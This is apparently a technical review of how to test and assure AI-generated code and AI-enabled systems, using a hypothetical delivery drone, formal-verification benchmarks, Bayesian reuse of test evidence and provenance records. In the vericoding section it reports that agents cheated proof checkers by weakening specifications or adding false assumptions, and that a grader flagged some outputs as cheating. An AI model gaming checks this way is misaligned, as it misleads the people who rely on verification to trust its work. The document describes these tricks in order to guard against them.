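- Before the code enters a project, reviewers must look for vulnerabilities, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs and licence problems, among other things.
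- Projects must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

Developers remain fully accountable for the result, which gives them a reason to review code carefully but no extra time to do it.

Some of the wording allows weak checks. Only the rule on critical functions explicitly requires a human reviewer, so a project could try to satisfy the others with an AI reviewer. That rule also doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the developer who asked the agent for the change. A strict project could add both requirements itself.

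Research and prototype software is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use. That makes sense for experiments that nobody will field. But when a successful prototype makes that transition, its team may have to review months of generated code at once, just as commanders are asking for the system.

The instruction also requires operational testers to accept validated results from automated tests, if these are realistic enough. This saves them from repeating work. But if agents wrote both the tests and the code, someone has to validate the tests independently, or the results may only show that the tests and the code agree. Projects must still plan periodic, independent cyber tests by the government.

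### Can reviewers keep up?

A US defence guide on Code.mil describes generative AI as turning engineers from creators into reviewers. If a reviewer can carefully read 200 lines an hour for four hours a day, an agent that writes 8,000 lines a day needs ten reviewers. These rates are assumptions, but an agent can easily write code faster than anyone could plausibly read it.

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer came to review about 1.6 times as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

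Reviewers who hurry also miss more faults. Suppose 5% of changes contain a fault and reviewers catch 80% of the faults. Of 100 changes, five are faulty and one of those gets through. If the volume triples to 300 and reviewers catch only 60%, six get through.

Reviewing only critical changes reduces the workload. Suppose the delivery company makes 1,000 changes a week, of which 50 affect safety, and each of those takes half an hour to review. That is 25 hours of work a week, which a small team can do. But this approach depends on identifying those 50 correctly. If the company misses 4% of them, two safety-related changes a week skip human review, or about 100 a year.

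Critical code is easy to misclassify. For example, an agent might tidy up a function that converts feet to metres. The company lists this function under its map display, but the landing controller uses it too. Software can trace which functions the controller calls and mark them all as critical. This catches the conversion function but gives reviewers a longer list to check.

The company can measure how well people review changes by planting a few known faults among them. If reviewers start to miss these faults, the company can slow the agents down until the reviewers catch up. Many companies will be reluctant to do this because it wastes some of the agents' speed.

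### A small checker for code from any source

Engineers can use mathematical proof to check generated code without reading all of it. An engineer writes a specification in formal logic, and an agent supplies a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A separate program, the checker, then confirms that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

An agent may need hours of failed attempts to find a proof, but checking a finished one is mechanical. A careless or malicious agent can produce a bad program, but a sound checker will reject any invalid proof it submits. Engineers can therefore use an untrusted generator and concentrate their trust in the checker.

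How much code testers have to trust depends on the language. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks every proof. Experts can read the kernel, and other teams can rewrite it independently. Dafny and Verus turn the program and its specification into logical formulas and give them to an automatic solver. The solver does much of the proving for the agent, but it is far larger than Lean's kernel, and a bug in it could let a false claim through.

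For the drone, let *l* be the lidar reading in metres, let *s* mean that the contact switch is on, and let stop(*l*, *s*) mean that the controller stops the motors. The specification has two rules, which must hold for every possible *l* and *s*:

1. stop(*l*, *s*) ⇒ (*l* < 0.2 and *s*)
2. (*l* < 0.2 and *s*) ⇒ stop(*l*, *s*)

The first rule prevents the controller from stopping the motors too early. The second is necessary because a controller that never stops the motors would still satisfy the first.

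Suppose an agent types 2 metres instead of 0.2, a fault that the three tests in the mutation-testing example missed. With a reading of 1 metre and the switch on, the controller would stop the motors, which breaks the first rule. No valid proof exists, so the checker rejects the program even though nobody tested that case.

In this small example, the specification is about as long as the code. Proof saves more reading when the program is much longer than the rules. A real controller would have thousands of lines to filter sensor readings and handle faults, but the same two rules could still apply to its final decision.

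Agents can still cheat if engineers let them edit the wrong part of the file. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the tricks that the benchmark guarded against. An agent can replace the specification with one that is always true, or tell the checker to assume something false, from which any conclusion follows. Engineers can prevent these tricks by locking the specification and rejecting unapproved assumptions.

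DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. The proof checker then counts as a verification tool, so the company would have to qualify it, but at one of the lower levels.

### How often agents succeed

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, including some faulty ones that they left out of the experiments. They gave each model five attempts on most tasks and showed it the checker's error messages between attempts.

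The headline success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. Most tasks needed only one function, and a solution typically took fewer than 100 lines.

The rates are lower for harder algorithms. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides matching specifications in the three languages for 77 classical algorithms, such as finding shortest paths in a network. These require an agent to prove facts about a whole data structure, which is harder than proving facts about one operation.

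*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole software projects. It converted 43 real projects into Lean, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, and gave each agent 90 minutes per project to write the code and the proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 eight and Claude Sonnet 5 two.

| Study | Task | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
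| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly single functions | Dafny 67.5%, Verus 30.9%, Lean 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Classical algorithms | Dafny 42.9%, Verus 24.7%, Lean 11.7% |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | Whole projects | Lean 63% |

(The middle row comes from single runs and counts only programs that used the requested algorithm, as judged by a language model.)

Results in Lean have improved quickly, from 18% on small functions to 63% on whole projects, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Ye and colleagues used newer models, gave them full access to Lean's tools, and tested them on different tasks. Better methods also help. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that combining automatic solvers with detailed proofs raised success on one Lean benchmark from 15% to 55% when the agent had a small computing budget. Newer models have come out since these experiments, so current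 rates are probably higher.

GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications in Ye and colleagues' benchmark, which averages 63 per project. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed almost none of the projects, since 0.873⁶³ is about 0.0002. But the failures clustered, and in a typical unfinished project, many specifications depended on a few general facts that the agent never discovered. Retrying each proof separately would therefore do little for the hardest projects. Some agents also tried shortcuts, and the grader rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications as cheating.

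When a proof fails, engineers at least know that something is unfinished. The program may still be correct, so a low success rate mostly wastes time and computing power.

### When the specification is wrong

A valid proof can do harm if the specification is wrong, because it gives people confidence in the wrong program. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2 and 3, the program could return 1, 2 and 3, or only 1 and 3. A formal specification settles which one it must return, but if the specification's author guessed wrong about what the user meant, the agent will prove that the program meets a specification the user didn't want.

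The drone has a similar problem. The controller must stop the motors within half a second of touchdown, but on a sloping lawn one leg touches first. If touchdown means the first contact, the motors may stop while the drone is still tilting. Software can check that a specification is well formed, but the specification can still express the wrong relation, as *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out.

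Wrong specifications are common even in benchmarks. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Some of the weak ones let trivial programs pass. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of errors in 10% of another benchmark's specifications, which its creators had checked with tests.

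A specification can also omit something that users take for granted, such as speed. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that proved its solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming-contest problems met their specifications. When the researchers converted those 52 programs to Python and ran the contest's own tests, six passed, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. Python's slowness may explain some of the failures, but the specifications also didn't require fast code.

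Agents sometimes use this freedom to make the proof easier. In several of Ye and colleagues' projects, the agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specification. For a monthly report, this might be an improvement, because simple code is easier to maintain.

Engineers have several ways to test a specification before relying on it:

- They can try it on examples, to see whether it accepts a good result and rejects a bad one.
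- They can remove one clause at a time and look for bad programs that would then pass, as Zhao and colleagues did for some of their hardest tasks. If a sorting specification doesn't say that the output must contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass.
- They can ask an agent to prove that no program could meet the specification. This helped Ye and colleagues find several errors that their own reviewers had missed.
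- They can compare it with a second specification that someone else wrote, if one exists.

Verification tools cannot show what the customer wanted. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that these tools are designed to check a program against a specification and offer little help in judging the specification itself. People still have to read the specification, and it may be long. Ye and colleagues' projects have between three and four specifications for every function.

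Having a model write the specification saves that work, but the code and the specification can again share a misreading of the requirements. In the earlier example, 30 of the 50 faulty functions passed their tests for that reason. If proofs replaced the tests and the model writing the specifications misread the requirements just as often, the proofs would catch the other 20. The remaining 30 would still be proved correct, because their specifications would contain the same mistakes.

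### The physical world and learned components

The two rules for the drone refer to the lidar reading, while its owners care about its height. To prove anything about the true height *h*, engineers need an assumption about the sensor, such as an error of at most 10 centimetres:

|*l* − *h*| ≤ 0.1

If the controller stops the motors only when *l* is below 0.2, then *h* is below 0.3, so the drone can't fall more than 30 centimetres. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about the lidar's accuracy. In the first of Amazon's crashes, the lidar was wrong by about 66 metres. With an error that large, the contact switch on the invented drone might still prevent a crash, but the proof would no longer guarantee anything about height.

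Proof therefore narrows testers' job to checking whether the assumption holds in rain, over wet grass and after a software update. Testers can also have the drone compare the lidar with another sensor in flight and hover if the two disagree.

The proof may also cover only the source code, in which case Thompson's problem still applies. Engineers can use a compiler that has its own proof, such as CompCert for the C language, or test the compiled program as they would without a proof. They also need to test on the real computer, since a proof about the program's logic doesn't cover a failing memory chip or a processor too busy to respond in time.

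Learned components are even harder to prove correct, because nobody can write a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels show a dog. Engineers can prove narrower properties of a detector, for example that its answer for a given photograph will stay the same if the pixels change by less than a set amount. Such a proof covers only that photograph and slight variations of it, and the detector's answer may still be wrong.

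They can also prove rules about how the controller uses the detector's output, for instance that the drone never descends while the detector reports an obstacle. If the detector misses the dog, the drone can land on it without breaking the rule, so the company still has to measure the detector's miss rate in trials.

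## How much test evidence survives when a system is regenerated?

Those trials would measure only one version of the detector, so the count restarts if the delivery company retrains it. Tests of the landing controller likewise apply only until agents rewrite it. A company that changes its product once a year has time to start testing again, but one that releases a new version every week needs to know which of last week's results still apply.

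### Rerunning the tests that a change affects

Software teams usually deal with this through regression testing. Large test suites can take too long to rerun after every edit, so engineers work out what the edit could affect. If a programmer changes the function that smooths the lidar readings, a tool traces which other functions use its output and selects the tests that run any of them. If those tests pass, the engineers assume the earlier results from the other tests still hold.

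Skipping tests that run only unchanged code saves work only when changes are small. Suppose each test runs 20 functions and a release changes functions at random. Engineers can skip 82% of the tests if the release changes 1% of the functions, 12% if it changes 10%, and about one test in a million if an agent rewrites half of them. Real edits tend to cluster, which leaves more tests unaffected, but a complete rewrite like Bun's leaves none.

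Retraining a detector may change every parameter without changing any code, and no tool can trace which photographs the change affects. *Digital Engineering for Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, 2023) lists effective regression testing for AI-enabled systems as a research need. Engineers can at least rerun all the test photographs cheaply, but they can't do the same with test flights.

The dispatch agent can change even when the company's own code doesn't, because the supplier may replace the language model underneath it. An analysis of code changes would then select no tests. The company's contract could require the supplier to give notice of model changes, or the company could keep using a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers one. When the model changes, the company should treat the agent as new.

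Richard and colleagues describe a military system that changes without a new model. It maintains a picture of the battlefield across shifts, and each incoming officer inherits the system's earlier inferences mixed in with its observations. Those inferences affect what the system does next, but nobody has declared a new version, so nothing prompts a retest. Regression testing has no method for setting a new baseline in such a case.

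### Giving old trials partial credit

Earlier, the company needed 2,995 approaches without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that its detector misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000. Repeating them for each weekly release would take 155,740 approaches a year, or about 427 a day.

It could instead give the old trials partial credit. If each old trial counts as a fraction *w* of a new one, then:

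effective trials = *w* × old trials + new trials

At *w* = 0.5, the 2,995 old trials count as 1,497.5 new ones, so about 1,500 new trials are enough. The table assumes a full set of trials for the first release and the same weight at every later one. An old result therefore counts for less with each release, and at *w* = 0.5 a trial from three releases ago counts as an eighth of a new one.

| Weight *w* | New trials per release | Trials in a year | Chance of passing a detector that misses 1 in 1,000, if old trials are irrelevant |
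|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 155,740 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1,498 | 79,393 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 18,295 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 30 | 4,525 | 97% |

The last column shows the risk of passing a bad detector if the guess is wrong. If the new detector has nothing in common with the old one, only the new trials can reveal its faults, and the risk rises from 5% to 0.05^(1 − *w*). A company that sets *w* to 0.9 saves almost nine-tenths of its flights, but if that choice is wrong, the test will probably pass a detector that it should reject.

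### Power priors and the choice of weight

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution of beliefs about the miss rate *p* before seeing the data. She multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data at each value of *p*, to get the posterior, the distribution of her updated beliefs. For *n* trials without a miss, the likelihood is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

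A power prior includes old data by raising their likelihood to the power *w*. With *m* old trials and *n* new ones, all without a miss, and an initial prior π(*p*), the posterior is:

posterior ∝ π(*p*) × [(1 − *p*)ᵐ]ʷ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ = π(*p*) × (1 − *p*)^(*wm* + *n*)

The final exponent is the effective number of trials. If the initial prior treats all miss rates as equally likely, 2,994 effective trials give a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, so this method and the earlier one give nearly the same result. Statisticians use power priors mainly in medicine, to borrow results from earlier clinical trials.

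Critics object that the method doesn't supply *w*. Statisticians can treat *w* as unknown and estimate it from the data, but this works badly. If they multiply the terms above and average over *p*, the support for each *w* is proportional to 1/(*wm* + *n* + 1), which is highest at *w* = 0 even though the old and new results agree perfectly. Rescaling the prior for each *w* corrects this and gives (*wm* + 1)/(*wm* + *n* + 1). After 2,995 old trials and 100 new ones, this comes to 0.97 for *w* = 1, 0.94 for *w* = 0.5 and 0.75 for *w* = 0.1, so full credit has only 1.3 times as much support as one-tenth credit. To learn much about *w*, the company would have to fly many of the trials it hoped to avoid.

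Engineers therefore have to justify *w* from what they know about the change. Littlewood and Strigini looked for a measure of how similar two software products are and concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that none exists. They asked, for example, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system. A controller that an agent has regenerated does the same job as its predecessor but may contain entirely different code, so the company can't infer much from the shared purpose.

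The safety standard IEC 61508 avoids the problem by effectively setting *w* to zero. It accepts experience from past use only if the system and conditions are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this may be too strict. Small changes can reduce reliability drastically but rarely do, so old evidence remains relevant, though they agree that it's hard to say how relevant.

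### Claiming that the new version is no worse

Engineers may find it easier to defend the simpler claim that the new version fails no more often than the old one. Some regulators already use similar claims. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety "at least equivalent".

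Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, express this as a probability *c* that the new version is no worse. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every prior that fits the engineers' limited beliefs and reports the worst result. If the old version's failure probability is known to be *y*, the new version's expected failure probability after *n* clean trials is at most:

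[*c* *y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*) *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ] / [*c*(1 − *y*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ]

Here *z* is the new version's failure probability if it is worse than the old one, set to the value that makes the result highest.

Suppose years of service have shown that the old detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, an inferior detector would miss every obstacle, so the expected miss rate before any trials is 1.1%, or 11 times the old rate. After 300 trials without a miss, the worst-case expected rate falls to just over 1 in 1,000. If the engineers were only 90% sure before the trials, it would still fall to about 1 in 880.

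Three hundred trials help this much because they rule out a disastrous detector, though they are less good at ruling out a mediocre one. In the 99% case, the worst value of *z* is about 1 in 230, and a detector that bad would pass all 300 trials 27% of the time. The result is also an average, which is a weaker claim than 95% confidence in a limit. The company also needs to know the old miss rate, which 2,995 clean trials alone don't establish.

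The same reasoning shows a problem with full credit, where a power prior with *w* = 1 uses beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues warn that engineers who do this will be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly better.

For example, engineers might be 90% sure that the old detector misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, but think there is a 10% chance that it misses half. If they applied the same odds to the new detector, 100 trials without a miss would practically rule out the bad case. But a new detector that is "no worse" than the old one might miss 1 in 100 if the old one misses half, and it would then pass all 100 trials 37% of the time. Allowing for this, the expected miss rate after 100 trials without a miss is about 1 in 2,000, five times what the engineers would have calculated.

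The value of *c* needs justifying too. Salako and colleagues describe several possible grounds for it:

- Engineers fixed known faults and left everything else alone. Fixes sometimes introduce new faults, so the company's record of past fixes limits its confidence.
- Better people or methods produced the new version. This makes improvement likely on average, but an unusually good old version may still beat an unusually poor new one.
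- Engineers added an independent safety monitor that can step in but can't otherwise interfere. The new system then fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too.

A regenerated system rarely qualifies on the first ground, because the agent may have changed much more than the fault. The third ground fits better if agents leave the existing system unchanged and add the monitor separately.

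The company could also rely on its record of past releases. Littlewood and Strigini use the standard result that if a method has succeeded in all *n* past attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After a year of 52 weekly releases, none worse than the one before, that chance would be 98%. Reaching 99% would take 98 releases, or almost two years, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model that writes the code. The company would also have to measure each release well enough to know that it was no worse than the one before.

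*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* applies the conservative approach to trials that may not be independent. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in future. These methods make their assumptions explicit, but engineers still have to supply and justify those assumptions.

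### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Some systems can't be run long enough to demonstrate the reliability they need, even if they never change. Littlewood and Strigini examined the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system.

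They calculated what a tester can conclude if software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, starting from no particular belief about its reliability. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours is:

*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion more, testers would first need to observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take one test rig about 114,000 years.

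Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the remaining faults are the ones that show up least often. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364. Each fix may also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence that it hadn't except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

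Stronger prior beliefs would help, but someone has to justify them. Littlewood and Strigini considered good development methods, proofs, redundant versions and a record of similar products, and concluded that even combined, these fall well short. They recommended designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection.

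Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now about whether the test harness and the oracle could be trusted. They also said that they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, as was commonly thought, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

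Some practitioners object to such numbers because they think that nobody can measure the probability of design faults and that demanding a figure encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a calculation showing only weak grounds for confidence is still useful, because decision-makers can see from it how much risk they are accepting.

Frequent change makes the limit much tighter. If the delivery company has 1,000 drones that each fly four hours a day, each weekly release flies 28,000 hours before the next one replaces it. If old hours carry over with weight *w* at each release, the total can never exceed 28,000/(1 − *w*), however many years the company operates. That is 56,000 hours at *w* = 0.5 and 280,000 at *w* = 0.9. To claim even odds of a million hours without a failure, the company would have to justify a weight above 0.97 at every release. Alternatively, it could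 release less often, since a version that stays in service for 36 weeks would reach a million hours without counting any from earlier versions.

### Keeping changes in one place

The company can preserve more evidence by limiting what each release may change. It might run the program that stops the motors on a separate processor, forbid agents to edit that program, and let them regenerate the route planner every week. The interface between the two programs, which specifies what each may send the other, would stay fixed.

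Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of separation, through separate hardware or protected memory, so that engineers can understand how each part affects the whole. But they warn that even in mechanical structures, strengthening one part can move the strain to another that wasn't designed for it. Similarly, a new route planner could make the drone descend at two metres per second when testers had tried the motor program only at speeds up to one. Even though the motor program hadn't changed, its test results wouldn't cover the new descents.

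The fixed interface therefore has to specify permitted values, such as a maximum descent speed, as well as the message format. Simple software can then reject anything outside the tested range. This is much harder for a group of AI agents that exchange ordinary text, because nobody can list all the messages they might send. Richard and colleagues suggest freezing the layers that take action and letting only others, such as memory, adapt. The frozen layers may still act on a bad memory, so they need their own checks.

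The case for separation is based mostly on engineering principle. Littlewood and Strigini do not measure how much test evidence separation preserves, and the amount would differ from system to system.

### Fielding in stages

In staged fielding, a company gives a new version to a few users first and releases it to more only if it works. This reduces the harm from a bad release while the company collects evidence, but it doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed.

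Suppose a new controller crashes once in every 10,000 flights, and each of the 1,000 drones makes 20 flights a day. Installing it on the whole fleet would cause about 14 crashes in the first week. Installing it on only 20 drones would cause 0.28 on average, so there is a 76% chance that the company would see no crashes that week and install the faulty controller on the rest of the fleet.

The 20 drones would need to make about 30,000 flights, which would take 75 days, for a 95% chance of at least one crash. By then, a company that releases weekly would have produced ten newer versions. When releases are frequent, staged fielding is suitable only for finding common faults, or warning signs such as hard landings that occur much more often than crashes.

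Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that society could accept a less demanding safety requirement at the start of a system's life. They see this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which is more honest than overstating what the tests prove. For the drones, it might mean starting where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone.

### Monitoring against a fixed reference

Monitoring a system in service can detect changes that are missing from the release notes. Richard and colleagues cite monitors that compare an agent's recent behaviour with a baseline and adjust the baseline as the agent changes. In one experiment, these monitors detected sudden problems faster than fixed thresholds did.

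But an adjusting baseline can miss gradual decline. Suppose the number of late parcels rises by 1% a week, and the monitor raises an alarm when the current week is 5% worse than the average of the previous four. The gap is always about 2.5%, so the alarm never sounds, even though the number of late parcels rises by 68% in a year.

Richard and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to keep a frozen copy of the system that testers approved, including its model, settings and initial memory. The company would regularly run the copy on a sample of real mornings and compare its schedules with those of the agent in service. A growing difference would show that the agent had changed, but not whether the change was good. The company can do this only while it has access to the old model, and it may lose that access if the supplier withdraws the model.

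Monitoring also has to lead to action. Freeman argues that testers need to define which events in service should trigger new independent tests. Her plan left testing the monitoring process itself to later research.

### Digital twins need testing too

A digital twin, a virtual copy of the drone and its surroundings, could supply many of the trials that a weekly release needs. The company could simulate a million landings overnight, but those landings are evidence about the real drone only to the extent that the twin behaves like it.

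Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe a cautious way to deal with an assumption like this. Engineers estimate the probability that it holds, and assume that the system fails if the assumption is false. If there is a 5% chance that the twin omits something important, such as how wet grass affects the lidar, confidence in the drone can't exceed 95%, however many landings the company simulates.

Engineers can validate the twin by using it to predict the results of real flights before they take place. For example, they might predict the touchdown speed and sideways drift for 50 landings, then fly them and compare the results with the predictions. Freeman's programme lists this work and measuring the uncertainty in the twin's predictions among the things testers need before they can use digital twins.

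A twin's validation can also go out of date, even if the twin hasn't changed. A regenerated controller that descends twice as fast may meet turbulence near the ground that the old one never encountered, and nobody has compared the twin with reality in those conditions. If the same agents update both the controller and the twin, they may build the same mistake, such as the guessed 25-knot wind limit, into both.

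### Evidence that expires

Richard and colleagues recommend stating in advance which conditions would invalidate the evidence and making someone responsible for acting when one occurs. The drone company might set the following conditions.

| Evidence | Expires when |
|---|---|
| 2,995 clean approaches by the detector | engineers retrain it or change the camera, or deliveries start in a different kind of landscape |
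| Proof that the controller obeys the motor rules | anyone changes the controller, or the lidar's error exceeds the assumed 10 centimetres |
| Repeated runs of the dispatch agent | the supplier replaces the model, or late parcels leave the measured range |
| Validation of the digital twin | real landings differ from its predictions by more than an agreed amount |

Some conditions in the table concern the environment or the system's behaviour, so evidence can expire even if the company releases nothing. Expired results can still be useful. The company might give them less weight, or restrict where the drones can fly until it has new results. It needs to name a person who can impose those restrictions, because otherwise the drones could keep flying as before after a missed retesting deadline.

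Choosing the thresholds is difficult. If late parcels normally vary by three a day, an alarm at four will sound often, and one at 30 may sound too late. Richard and colleagues say one of the main unresolved issues is how much change in an agent's behaviour should trigger a new test, a return to the old version or withdrawal from service. Their idea of reopening approval after a system changes comes from aviation and nuclear power.

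### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulation offers a working model for planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, as long as it follows the plan.

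An aviation regulator could do the same for the drone's detector. A plan might allow retraining on new photographs from the same camera, provided that:

- the detector keeps the same structure and runs at the same speed;
- it finds at least as many obstacles of every type in a protected set of test photographs;
- it completes 300 new approaches without a miss;
- the company can restore the previous version within an hour.

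A new camera, or permission to land at night, would require a fresh application.

Before anyone is under pressure to release an update, the plan sets out what evidence it will need, but this doesn't make that evidence sufficient. The 300 approaches are enough only if the regulator has good reason to think that retraining rarely makes the detector worse. The regulator should therefore ask for the company's record and stop relying on the plan if updates start to fail.

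Pre-approval suits retraining better than regeneration. Engineers can describe in advance what will happen when they add 10,000 photographs to a training set, but not what will happen when they switch to a supplier's next model or use an agent that may restructure the whole controller to fix one fault. A pre-approved plan could still cover an agent's work if it limited the agent to certain files and kept the tests unchanged, but a rewrite beyond those limits would need approval as a new system.

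## What records of a system's creation do testers need?

To decide whether an update falls within a pre-approved plan, a regulator has to know what the company changed and how. If engineers retrained a detector, the regulator needs to know which photographs they added and which settings they used. If agents rewrote a controller, the information needed includes the agents' model, their prompt and the files they read.

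### From model cards to linked evidence

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and summarises its intended uses, how its developers evaluated it and how well it performed. A card for the drone's obstacle detector might fit on two pages. AI companies now publish much longer system cards for their leading models. These also cover safeguards, controls on use and sometimes outside assessments.

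In the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Cody and Beling argue that a system card is only a long model card. They want engineers to attach the evidence to an engineering model of the whole system, including the people, data and other equipment it depends on.

Their proposal builds on model-based systems engineering, in which engineers keep requirements, designs and test plans in one system model instead of separate documents. Every requirement, part, connection and test is a database item linked to the items it affects. The digital thread is the chain of links that runs from a customer's need through the requirement, design, code and tests to the system's record in service. An engineer can follow it in either direction, even when the linked items are stored in different software tools.

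Cody and Beling name eight kinds of evidence that the links should connect. The examples here are for the delivery drone.

| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance envelope | Miss rates by obstacle, light and weather, with the number of trials behind each |
| Data provenance and curation | Where each photograph came from, who labelled it and which ones engineers removed |
| Interface contracts | The fastest descent the route planner may request from the motor program |
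| Adaptation logic | What triggers retraining, and what the dispatch agent may store in its memory |
| Mission-level measures | The share of parcels that arrive undamaged and on time |
| Trust calibration | How often dispatchers accept bad schedules and reject good ones |
| Testbed outcomes | Results from simulated gardens and the test range |
| Traceability across the lifecycle | Links from each need to the code, tests and flights that bear on it |

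A careful company would collect most of this anyway, so the linking is the new part.

### What the links would reveal

A long system card might repeat the guessed 25-knot wind limit in five chapters. In a linked system model, all five entries would lead back to one requirement with no measurement, standard or calculation behind it. An engineer could find it by searching for requirements without a source. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns evaluators against pooling evidence without considering whether the pieces depend on each other, and links make such dependence easier to check.

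Links also help when something changes. If the company measures the wind in some gardens and lowers the limit, the system model can list the code, simulator settings, tests and manual pages that use the old figure. Someone with only documents has to search for "25 knots", and will miss the file in which an agent wrote 12.9 metres per second.

These advantages are plausible, but Cody and Beling report no experiment that compares testers who use linked evidence with testers who read a long document. The nearest thing to a demonstration comes from MITRE, a US research organisation. Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, added an AI planner to an existing system model of an autonomous ground vehicle. They then worked out what each type of diagram could tell a tester:

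- A diagram of internal connections shows which data enter and leave the AI component, so testers know which inputs to vary.
- A diagram of limits and conditions lets testers compare the vehicle's expected surroundings with its training data.
- A diagram of activities separates the steps the AI performs from those that people perform before and after it.

The MITRE team left it to future work to measure how useful any of this is. They also note that modelling a system doesn't fix an AI component's lack of common sense, so testers still have to test its behaviour thoroughly.

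The system model contains only the links that someone has made. If a language model drafts the wind requirement and cites an irrelevant report, a search for requirements without a source won't flag that requirement. A small company might get most of the benefit from a spreadsheet that lists each requirement with its source and tests. The case for a full system model is stronger for large systems that change often. Researchers could test this case fairly easily by planting 20 errors in a system's records, giving one group of testers a system card and another the linked version, and counting how many errors each group finds in a day.

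Test results also have to reach the system model in a form that software can read. Cody, Li and Beling (2024), in *On Extending the Automatic Test Markup Language (ATML) for Machine Learning*, adapted a standard format for testing electronics. They point out that model cards describe the model but not the test system. One of their sample records includes a dataset name, five rounds of training and validation, and a passing score of 0.8. The standard had no field for a dataset, so they added one, which other companies' software might not recognise. Their sample entry identifies the dataset only as "DataSet_123", which can't show whether anyone has changed the data since the test.

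### What each kind of record proves

Engineers can detect such changes with a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Most provenance records depend on these hashes. Changing one pixel in a photograph changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash when a modern hashing method is used.

**Bills of materials.** A software bill of materials lists a program's components, their versions and their origins. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), a US government agency formalised the idea in 2018, borrowing it from manufacturing. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the two most widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. If a coding agent adds someone else's library to the drone's software and a flaw in that library becomes public, the company can search its lists for every affected drone.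 The list doesn't show that a component is safe, and it may be incomplete, for instance if the agent copied 200 lines from the library instead of importing it.

An AI bill of materials lists models and datasets as well as software components. The version in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX and covers hardware, deployment and the people involved. It identifies a model by the hash of its file. This works for the obstacle detector, but the company can't hash a coding agent's model that runs on a supplier's servers, because it never receives the file. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that SPDX and CycloneDX now have fields for AI but that few people use them, partly because the lists have to be updated by hand.

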